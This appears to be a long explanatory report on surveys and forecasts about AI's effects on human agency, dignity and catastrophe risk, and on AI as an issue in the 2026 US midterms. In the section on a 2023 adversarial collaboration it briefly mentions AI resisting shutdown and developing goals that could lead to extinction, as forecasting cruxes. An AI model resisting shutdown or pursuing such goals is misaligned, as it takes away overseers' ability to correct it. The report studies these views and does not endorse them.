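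The actual results on agency are very close to this example. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reported that 44% of experts expected more negative than positive change, 29% expected more positive change, 16% an even mix and 8% little or no change. Half expected mostly negative change in deep thinking and in social and emotional intelligence, and 48% expected it in confidence and in trust in shared values. All five are large pluralities, but none is a majority.

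Most of the experts almost certainly expected AI to do more harm than good to deep thinking, to social and emotional intelligence, or to both. Half expected mostly negative change in deep thinking and half expected it in social and emotional intelligence, so the combined share is more than half unless exactly the same people gave both answers. This is a weaker claim than that most experts expect AI to harm human dignity, because people can expect harm to a human capacity without expecting harm to dignity.

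Answers to the centre's question about the overall effect support the claim less. Half of the experts expected changes for the better and for the worse "in fairly equal measure", 23% expected change mostly for the worse, and 16% mostly for the better. So 73% expected substantial harm, but 66% expected substantial good. Reporting only that most experts expect AI to harm what it means to be human leaves out that most also expect it to help.

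The share of experts who expected net harm may be higher than 23%. Those 23% chose "mostly for the worse for most people in the world", which is a stronger statement than "more negative change than positive change", the wording used for the separate traits. An expert who expected slightly more harm than good could have chosen the negative answer for agency and the middle one overall. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% of the experts expected mostly negative change in agency without choosing "mostly for the worse" overall. Still, a majority expected net harm only if more than half of those who chose the middle answer leaned towards the negative one.

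The choice of traits also affects the result. All 12 are things people do with their minds or feel about themselves, and AI could take over many of the tasks that exercise them. The canvassing published in 2024 covered a more varied list of 25 aspects of life, including medical care, transport and leisure as well as rights and privacy. More experts expected good than harm in 14 of these and the reverse in 11, though two of the 25 were nearly tied. A writer who counted topics in the same way could describe those experts as optimists.

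### Why the experts disagree about agency

The experts' essays help explain why they disagreed more about agency than about the other four traits. Lior Zalmanson, who studies the digital economy at Tel Aviv University, predicts that people will feel they are commanding perfect servants while the companies that control those servants shape their choices. If so, people could report having more control than ever while actually having less.

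Other pessimists expect people to lose the skills they need to decide things for themselves. Annette Markham, a professor of media literacy at Utrecht University, argues that people who hand over any kind of analysis to AI will gradually get worse at it through lack of practice. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack adds that most people find hard thinking unpleasant, so they will often let AI do it when they can. Charles Ess, an emeritus professor of ethics at the University of Oslo, worries even more about children who never get the chance to learn these skills.

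The optimists think AI will help people carry out decisions they couldn't carry out alone. Wayne Wei Wang, a researcher in law and computing at the University of Hong Kong, expects AI to support human judgement if developers keep using feedback from a wide range of people. Esther Dyson, an early internet investor, thinks AI can give individuals great power, which they could use to empower other people or to manipulate them.

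Much of this disagreement is about who will control the AI. If Ruth had an assistant that worked only for her, she could give it most of her paperwork and have more say over her life. She would lose some of that say if the assistant's maker earned money by steering her towards certain products. The centre's question doesn't specify which kind of AI people will mostly be using in 2035, so each expert has to guess.

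An expert's answer also depends on the date the question asks about. The futurist John Smart fears that most people will keep giving up agency over the next decade, but he can imagine trustworthy personal AI restoring it later. He describes this as a valley that people have to get through. An expert who shares his views should answer that the effect by 2035 will be mostly negative, even without expecting the harm to last.

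Most of the essays are gloomier than the answers to the overall question. Nearly 200 of the 301 experts wrote one, and the centre reports that an "overwhelming majority" of the writers focused on potential problems. Worried people may have been more likely to write, or the writers may have thought that problems needed more explanation than benefits. The essays fill 228 pages of the report, far more than the multiple-choice results, so a reader who skims it will probably get a darker impression than the percentages justify.

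### What the public expects

The American public is somewhat more pessimistic than the experts about agency. In July 2025, SSRS asked 1,005 adults about the same 12 traits for the centre. The table compares their answers with the experts'.

| Effect of AI by 2035 | Experts: negative | Experts: positive | Public: negative | Public: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep thinking | 50% | 21% | 53% | 14% |
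| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% | 55% | 9% |
| Confidence in own abilities | 48% | 16% | 43% | 17% |
| Agency | 44% | 29% | 49% | 11% |
| Being human overall | 23% | 16% | 25% | 9% |

On agency, the experts and the public differed mainly in the share who expected improvement, which was 29% of the experts and 11% of the public. Another 23% of the public expected an even mix, 6% expected little or no change and 12% didn't know, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025). Among members of the public who gave an opinion, about 55% expected mostly negative change. Among all the adults surveyed, the share was 49%, which is too close to half for a survey of this size to show whether a majority of adults expect harm to agency.

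The survey defined agency as "the ability to act independently in the world", which may have made the question harder to answer because it combines being able to do things with not depending on anyone else. AI could easily make people more capable but also more dependent. Perhaps experts were more likely than the public to be thinking about what people will be able to do, which would explain why more of them expected improvement.

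Like the experts, the public was more negative about separate traits than about the overall effect. On all 12 traits, more people expected harm than benefit. But Elon University's *Poll* reports that 41% expected the overall effect to be equally good and bad, 25% mostly bad and 9% mostly good.

A newer survey seems to show that most Americans expect AI to harm people's sense of purpose. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report that 64% of 1,505 adults in May 2026 agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose and meaning "by replacing human beings in most tasks". The other 36% agreed that AI will help people find greater purpose by freeing them from most routine tasks. In the 2025 survey, which allowed neutral answers, 42% expected a mostly negative effect on identity, meaning and purpose, and 9% expected a mostly positive one.

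The difference between 42% and 64% doesn't show that people became more pessimistic. In 2025 about 49% of adults took neither side, while the 2026 question forced a choice, and everyone in the published result took a side. If nobody's views changed, 22 points of that 49% went to the pessimistic side and 27 to the optimistic side. The people in the middle would then have leaned slightly towards optimism, even though the forced choice produced a large pessimistic majority.

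The two statements also differ in that the pessimistic one describes AI replacing people in most tasks, while the optimistic one describes it freeing them from most routine tasks. A respondent who expected AI to take over only routine work might have picked the optimistic statement just because it was closer to that forecast.

People seem to worry more about what AI will do to others than about what it is doing to them. In the 2026 survey, 55% of adults weren't confident that other people will keep their ability to think critically, while 15% were. Among people who use chatbots and similar tools, 42% said AI had improved their own critical thinking and 8% said it had made it worse. These users may be overrating themselves, since people whose judgement has declined may not notice, or they may be right about themselves and too pessimistic about everyone else.

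The survey also touches on dignity as respectful treatment and as a feeling of worth. Among users, 22% said they had felt manipulated by a chatbot, 7% said that thinking about AI made them feel obsolete always or very often, and 5% said the same about feeling useless. These answers describe experiences rather than predictions, and the centre could track them over time. They suggest that AI leaves few of its users feeling worthless, but they don't cover how people feel when others use AI to make decisions about them.

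### Summaries that change the results

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's page *Experts’ answers to questions about AI’s impact on individuals and society* reverses most of the results of the centre's own canvassing published in 2024. Its written description of a chart gives 79% as the share of experts who believe AI will have a positive effect on people's privacy, and 54% as the share who believe this about their basic human rights. Those are actually the shares who expected a negative effect.

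In the full results, 8% of the experts expected a mostly positive effect on privacy and 21% expected one on rights. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) also lists both among the areas where more than half of the experts worry that AI will do more harm than good. This finding also appears in the closing paragraphs of the page with the mistake.

The description gets the direction wrong for 21 of the 25 topics, all except shopping, daily work, medical care and transport. In it, most experts welcome AI's effects on warfare and elections, and 61% expect AI to damage the economy, when 61% actually expected it to help. The chart probably listed the negative answers first, and whoever described it seems to have mistaken them for the positive ones. Someone looking for experts' views on AI and human rights who read only that paragraph would learn the opposite of what the experts said.

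Smaller errors in the centre's summaries make people sound more worried than they were. The 2024 summary says that "most experts" were more concerned than not about AI's effects on relationships, employment and criminal justice, but 47% expected a mostly negative effect on relationships and 43% on employment. These were the largest groups, but they were not majorities. The centre makes the same mistake when it attributes its finding about the nine traits to "most experts".

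The public survey is also misreported. SSRS reports that more than half of adults expect AI to have "significant impacts" on human capacities. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026) changes this to a "significant negative impact" in a list of the center's past surveys. In the published table, between 38% and 55% of adults expected mostly negative change in each trait, and a quarter expected it overall, so the changed wording is true of a few capacities at most. The same page says that nearly two-thirds of adults think AI is likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking, but the statement 64% agreed with was about purpose and meaning and didn't mention agency or thinking.

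The full results of the 2024 canvassing also contain an error. The answers on criminal justice add up to 128%, and two of them, 25% and 42%, match the figures for politics and elections, so somebody probably copied them by accident. The other answers leave about 39% for the experts who expected a mostly negative effect. The reversed description gives 40% for criminal justice, which is almost certainly the correct figure for this group, mislabeled "positive" instead of "negative".

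## What do people with forecasting records predict?

In a 2026 survey, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) gave a 70% chance to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. But in a survey of the same panel weeks earlier, 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's overall impact on the United States to be positive. None of the published forecasts seems to be about dignity. The closest ones, on people's decisions, relationships and satisfaction with life, are mixed.

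### How to score a forecast

A forecaster, in the strict sense, gives probabilities for events that people can later check, and gets a score for accuracy. The usual measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is their average score over many questions.

Suppose two colleagues of Ruth, the bookkeeper, forecast whether their firm will let its AI system decide whose hours to cut by the end of 2027:

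| Forecaster | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| Ben | 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Asha does better if she is right and much worse if she is wrong. Exaggerating doesn't pay in the long run. If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecaster who answers *p* can expect a score of

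$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

A forecast can be scored only if people can settle the question, and the answer can depend on small details of the wording. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

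The question "Will AI harm human dignity by 2040?" is much harder to settle. Someone who thinks dignity is a worth that nobody can lose would answer "no" whatever happened. People who take dignity to mean respectful treatment or control over one's life would need to agree on how to measure it, then work out how much of any change was due to AI.

One way around this is to ask forecasters what a later panel will say. The institute does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work. It asks whether more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. A similar question about dignity would be easy to score, but it would measure the panel's future opinion, and the members could still mean different things by "dignity".

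### What the panel expects to go wrong

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including people from industry and academia. The panel also has about 60 superforecasters, the only participants chosen for their forecasting records, and some 1,400 members of the public.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked all three groups for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median answers were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Most of these experts and superforecasters therefore think such an event is more likely than not.

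The threshold for deaths is low, however, and one airliner crash caused by an AI error would meet it. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, with military systems next. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' median forecasts for whether and when it happens gives a chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

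Here the public expects less harm than the forecasters, although it is gloomier about AI in general. One likely reason is that the public expects AI to be less capable, and less capable AI would probably run fewer of the systems in which an error could kill 50 people. The institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

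The public may also underestimate how risk accumulates over time. A constant risk of just under 2% a year comes to 35% by the end of 2050, and just under 5% a year comes to 70%. Someone who thinks about one year at a time could easily regard both annual risks as "unlikely".

The panel gave far lower probabilities for a global catastrophe, meaning that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The institute asked about this under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

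| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even if progress is rapid, at least half of the experts put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at 10% or less. In that scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe to AI, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow.

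Experts also expect rapid progress to bring larger benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall to 500,000 by 2050 with rapid progress, but only to 1.65 million with slow progress. So a forecaster who assigns a high probability to a disaster doesn't necessarily expect AI to do more harm than good overall.

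### The nearest questions to dignity

In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel how AI will affect the United States and several human abilities over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these results:

| View of AI's effects | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
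| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get better at making difficult decisions | 58.3% | – | 36.9% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The question about difficult decisions is the closest to human agency, and most of the experts expected improvement. This fits Elon University's 2025 canvassing, in which experts were pessimistic about agency but more hopeful about decision-making. A person can get better at weighing a hard choice while losing the power to make it. For example, if a firm lets software allocate everyone's hours, an AI adviser may help an employee decide whether to resign, but she will still have no say over the hours.

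The answers on relationships are better evidence for the claim about dignity, because a clear majority of experts expected harm to something most people value deeply. At least 26.7% of the experts (58.3 + 68.4 − 100) must have expected people to get better at difficult decisions but worse at relationships.

Superforecasters were almost evenly split on whether AI would make people "worse" at forming relationships. The published percentages fit a group of 53, in which case 27 expected people to get worse and one changed answer would have removed the majority. These answers are also opinions rather than strict forecasts, because nobody can settle the question without first choosing a measure of "worse". A good record on scored questions is therefore less reason to trust them.

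A later survey, in June and July, did include a measure, the average score in Gallup's World Poll, which asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The global average was 5.44 in 2025, and the panel's median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 to 5.6 across most groups and scenarios. Some forecasters who expected flat or lower scores wrote that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose", but the medians don't suggest that most forecasters expect one large enough to lower the average.

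This is only weak evidence about dignity. People can adapt to having less control and give their lives the same score as before. Many forecasters also based their answers on the measure's stability, noting that it barely changed during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. It might not change much if people lost dignity either.

Political freedom is another possible stand-in for dignity, because people under authoritarian rule have less control over their lives. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040, as classified by the Economist Intelligence Unit. That is remarkably high for countries such as Germany and Japan, but most of the experts still don't expect it to happen.

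### Why 22 people failed to agree about catastrophe

In April and May 2023, an earlier project by the same institute had 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI work together for eight weeks, a method called adversarial collaboration. Their views remained far apart. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.

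The groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation doesn't recover for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the remaining gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much either. The participants looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, would find that AI could operate on its own and resist being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap by only about one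 percentage point.

They disagreed more about what would happen later. The concerned participants expected AI to far surpass people sooner, and thought it more likely to develop goals that could lead to human extinction. They were also less confident that it would remain difficult for an advanced AI to kill everyone, or that society would respond adequately to the danger.

These disagreements came from different ideas about what to treat as normal. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many large mammals, and saw AI as the next more intelligent species. It was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

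The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population and very low self-reported well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics took the risk of very bad outcomes seriously, but mainly doubted that one as extreme as extinction would come this century.

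Scoring can hardly settle the original dispute, partly because nobody could do it if humanity died out. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, a forecast of 20% will get a Brier score of 0.04, which is very good. The sceptics gave that outcome a probability only about 1.25 times as high as the concerned group did (99.88% ÷ 80%).

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates of AI risk said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to it after OpenAI released GPT-4.

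### How risk specialists rated loss of agency

The 2026 Delphi study of 272 specialists includes loss of human agency among its 24 risk domains. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines it as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control. This could leave people disempowered, less able to shape a fulfilling life, or mentally weakened. Of all the subjects in these surveys, loss of agency may be the closest to dignity in the sense of control over one's life.

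For each risk they knew about, the specialists divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or something comparably bad, such as a global collapse of democracy. The specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks.

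Loss of agency wasn't among the five risks they rated most severe, which were:

- dangerous capabilities
- competition between developers or states
- weapons and cyberattacks
- concentration of power
- false information

The specialists also rated the risks assuming that governments and companies make practical, affordable efforts to reduce them. They still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, but only five exceeded 10%. Loss of agency wasn't one of those five, so its figure must be between 5% and 10%.

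That isn't the probability that people will lose agency. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, lists ten kinds of harm that the specialists could consider. They include deaths, financial loss, and harm to privacy and human rights, but not loss of agency or dignity. A specialist who was certain that people would hand over most of their decisions to AI, but expected none of the listed harms to follow, would have had to give a low rating. The scale can also make a minor problem sound serious, because one death was enough for harm to count as "substantial".

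A separate question asked all 272 specialists to choose the three risks that concerned them most, without using the scale. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Loss of agency wasn't in the top five, so at most 21.6% chose it, although 46.7% named it as an area of expertise. At least a quarter of the specialists therefore named it as an area of expertise but were more concerned about three other risks. They could still have considered it important, since they had only three choices.

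The related risk of relying too much on AI ranked eighth on this question but only 20th for severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the specialists may have cared about effects that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. If so, the scale probably understates their concern about agency too. The paper also suggests that people overestimate risks outside their own field, which could explain the gap because everyone answered the question about concerns but only those with relevant expertise rated severity.

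These specialists seem more pessimistic than the forecasting panel's experts. They gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe by 2030 without new measures. The panel's medians imply about a 16% chance by 2031 of any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion. A catastrophe as the specialists' study defines it requires far more deaths, so it should be less likely.

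This is partly because the Delphi study's definition also includes harms such as the collapse of democracy or privacy, and because its figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up. Selection probably matters too, because the researchers recruited people who work on harms from AI, let some nominate themselves, and had them rate only the risks they specialised in. The researchers acknowledge that forecasters with track records might have given better-calibrated probabilities.

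### Do good records carry over to distant questions?

Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions whose answers became known within months or a few years. Critics, including some professional forecasters, doubt that the skill carries over to questions about 2050 or 2100. Nobody can improve at forecasting 2100 by checking their results. Forecasters may even learn bad habits from short-term questions, because "things will change less than people think" is usually a good rule for the next six months but may not be for decades.

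Suppose a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any given year. One forecaster answers 2% every year, which is correct, and another answers 0%. The chance that ten years pass without a pandemic is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and in those decades the forecaster who thinks pandemics are impossible gets the better score.

Defenders of superforecasters reply that a long enough record on many different unlikely events would expose that mistake. They also point out that no one has a record on century-long questions, and that superforecasters have often been more accurate than specialists on questions with checkable answers. The specialists have thought about AI for longer, but many chose the field because they were already worried.

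Recent forecasts about AI itself give the critics some support. In the survey that began on 20 April 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task, measured in the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Almost all the progress that the median forecaster expected over about eight months had happened in three weeks.

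In November 2026, METR reported that the length of task AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). If the length AI can complete 80% of the time grew at the same rate after May, it would have passed eight hours around October 2026, whereas the median expert had expected this in 2030. The comparison is rough because METR had moved to new, harder tasks, but the forecasts look far too cautious.

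Superforecasters have begun to raise their estimates of AI's impact. The institute asks its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 is the "technology of the century", like electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the increase among experts.

The median expert's probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow. If the panel underestimated the speed of progress, it may therefore have underestimated the harm too, though not necessarily. Its forecasts for the rapid scenario would then matter more, including those for longer lives and fewer deaths from disease.

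### Does the wording of the scenarios steer the answers?

In the panel's first survey, the institute offered only three scenarios for 2030, describing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Critics objected that even the slow scenario involved impressive AI that could do parts of many skilled jobs. Respondents who expected much less still had to choose it, and might have come to see slow progress as the lowest reasonable forecast.

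The critics also found that the institute had misreported the answers. It wrote that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. But the question asked what share of the panel would later say that each scenario best matched reality. A forecaster who was certain of moderate progress, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for the rapid scenario. The institute agreed that its description of the figures needed the words "best matching" and promised to correct the report.

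Defenders of the survey replied that people who expected less than the slow scenario could still choose it as "best matching", because it was the closest of the three. They added that if many experts had found that scenario too ambitious, it should have received far more than 28% of the weight. One critic answered that a result can't show what people would have said if the question had been worded differently. That is correct, but the defenders' point still makes it less likely that the wording had a very large effect on the experts' answers.

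For the catastrophe forecasts of 2026, forecasters had to assume that one of two scenarios was true, so their answers don't depend on how likely they thought it was. But if the same people answered for both, the contrast may have encouraged them to give very different numbers. The institute could test this by showing each forecaster only one scenario, chosen at random.

This dispute doesn't affect the forecasts of 62%, 70% and 35% for a major harm event, or the answers on decisions and relationships, because the institute attaches no scenario to them.

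## Do these opinions affect votes and laws?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but no more than about 3% call it the country's most important issue. AI probably decided few votes for Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. But opposition to data centres decided dozens of local ballots, and many candidates campaigned as if they could lose votes over AI.

People give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI should slow down, but they usually have to give something up to act on that opinion. Ruth, the bookkeeper, might like a candidate's plans to regulate AI but dislike the candidate's plans to raise her taxes, and she has only one vote for both. If her town voted separately on banning data centres, she could decide that question on its own, but she might still hesitate because the building firm that employs her could win the contract to build one.

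Questions about hypothetical candidates leave out such conflicts. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) reports that in January 2024, 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, told the AI Policy Institute they would prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI. But a real candidate also has a party and positions on other issues.

### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

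People are least likely to name AI as an important issue when they have to answer in their own words. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that when The New York Times and Siena asked voters in October what mattered most in deciding their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, while 22% named the economy, the top answer. When Reuters and Ipsos had people pick the most important problem facing the country from a list, 3% picked AI. A list reminds people of issues they wouldn't have thought of, which may explain some of the difference.

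After the election, the Republican firm Cygnal polled people on what had driven their votes, and AI came last, with 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Yet *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. A voter can have many major factors but only one most important issue, so somebody who voted mainly on the cost of living, and blamed data centres for part of her electricity bill, would count towards the 56% but not towards Cygnal's 1%. The exit poll also asked about AI directly, and people may call something a major factor just because a pollster mentioned it.

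Fewer than 1% of voters in battleground states named AI as their most important issue, but even fewer named crime, gun policy or racism, so a tiny share doesn't prove that people are indifferent to an issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters chose the economy as their most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, which left roughly 3 in 10 for everything else.

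The 2026 results have no published counterpart from 2023, so it is hard to say exactly how AI's ranking has changed since then. But the change must be small. If fewer than 0.5% of voters name AI unprompted now, that share can't have risen by more than half a percentage point, even from zero. On the Reuters/Ipsos question, the largest possible rise is three points. Hashim and colleagues write that AI affected almost nobody's vote at the previous election, which is plausible, though they give no figure.

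Even a small group can matter in a close race. Brad Carson leads Public First, a network of campaign groups that favours AI regulation (not the research company that polled for ITIF). He argues that politicians win by combining small groups of voters who care intensely about different issues. If 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other because of AI, the margin changes by two percentage points. But many people who put AI first would have voted for the same candidate anyway, so the effect is probably smaller.

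### Using AI while distrusting it

Americans used AI more in March 2026 than a year earlier and thought worse of it. The table shows how answers to Quinnipiac University polls changed.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Has used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Has used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Has never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% |
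| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI may make my own job obsolete (employed adults) | 21% | 30% |

Trust barely changed. In March, 76% of adults thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. Since 51% had used AI for research, at least 27% (51 + 76 − 100) had done so without trusting it most of the time. People can use a tool for a first answer and then check it, so this isn't necessarily the "contradiction" that Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, calls it.

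People may also use AI because everyone around them does. In an Ipsos poll from March 2026 that Public Citizen cites, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it, so at least 42% agreed with both. Acquiescence bias may have raised both figures, but the two views are compatible. A translator who gives up AI tools won't slow AI down and may lose work to colleagues who keep them, whereas a law would apply to those colleagues too.

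Many of the people who came to expect harm from AI may have been forming their first opinion of it, rather than becoming disappointed with it as users. Between the two Quinnipiac polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, while the share who expected more good fell by only four. The share with no opinion fell by the other seven points, from 18% to 11%.

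Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to calm people either. Among those who felt they knew a great deal about it, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited (12% compared with 3%).

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins. Hashim and colleagues report that in almost half of the key battleground races, the party's House campaign committee had mentioned AI or data centres in the messages it publishes for allied groups. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

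Republicans used the issue too. A super PAC backed by Donald Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centres. (A super PAC is a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited money but can't coordinate with candidates.) One advertisement in Montana featured the researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. The Democratic committee mainly attacked Republicans who had supported tax breaks for data-centre developers, which is a different complaint from AI moving too fast.

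By Gage's count, super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million. Groups that want faster development and lighter regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want stronger safeguards spent $44.4 million. The largest network on the industry's side, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Anna Brockman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But AI companies' money went to both sides. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of Carson's network, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

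The industry's side did well in the most expensive primary but badly in the general election. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites these figures from The Intercept. Bores lost in June but told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

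*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that in November Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it had entered, for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Two groups on the other side had campaigned against 11 candidates, all of whom lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the cryptocurrency and AI industries together and reports that their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the next morning.

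These records are weak evidence of what voters think of AI. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, but so did Republicans in many races without AI money. A group can also get a perfect record by targeting candidates who were already likely to lose.

### The votes on data centres

Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Mills reports that they approved 27 measures restricting data centres or expressing opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that several Ohio towns banned data centres that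 use more than 25 megawatts, while others banned them altogether.

The 41 places weren't a random sample of the country, because some of the measures were responses to particular projects in towns where opponents had already organised. But the results agree with national polling. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, adults said by 65% to 24% that they would oppose an AI data centre in their community.

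It is less clear how much of this opposition to data centers is about AI. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of these was about AI itself, so we can't tell from the answers how many people also wanted to slow the technology down. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the data centers, though he warns against dismissing the practical objections as irrational.

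Voters who only want lower electricity bills could end up slowing AI development. Hashim reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs warned its clients of temporary bans that might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

### Did AI move votes, or did politicians only think so?

The local ballots are the only results in which voters decided a question about AI infrastructure on its own. The evidence that the issue of AI changed votes in the congressional elections is much weaker.

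CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, and concludes that this opposition helped the party. But the same pattern could appear even if no voters changed sides. Suppose that 55 of 100 voters are loyal Democrats and 45 are loyal Republicans, and that 80% of the Democrats and 60% of the Republicans oppose data centres. Then 44 of the 71 opponents (62%) would vote Democratic, as they would have done anyway. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre but still voted mainly for their own party, which suggests that the issue changed few of their votes.

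Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that data centres did matter, but reports that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats couldn't stand out by opposing them. Another possibility is that Democrats ran such advertisements mostly in difficult races, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the advertisements worked.

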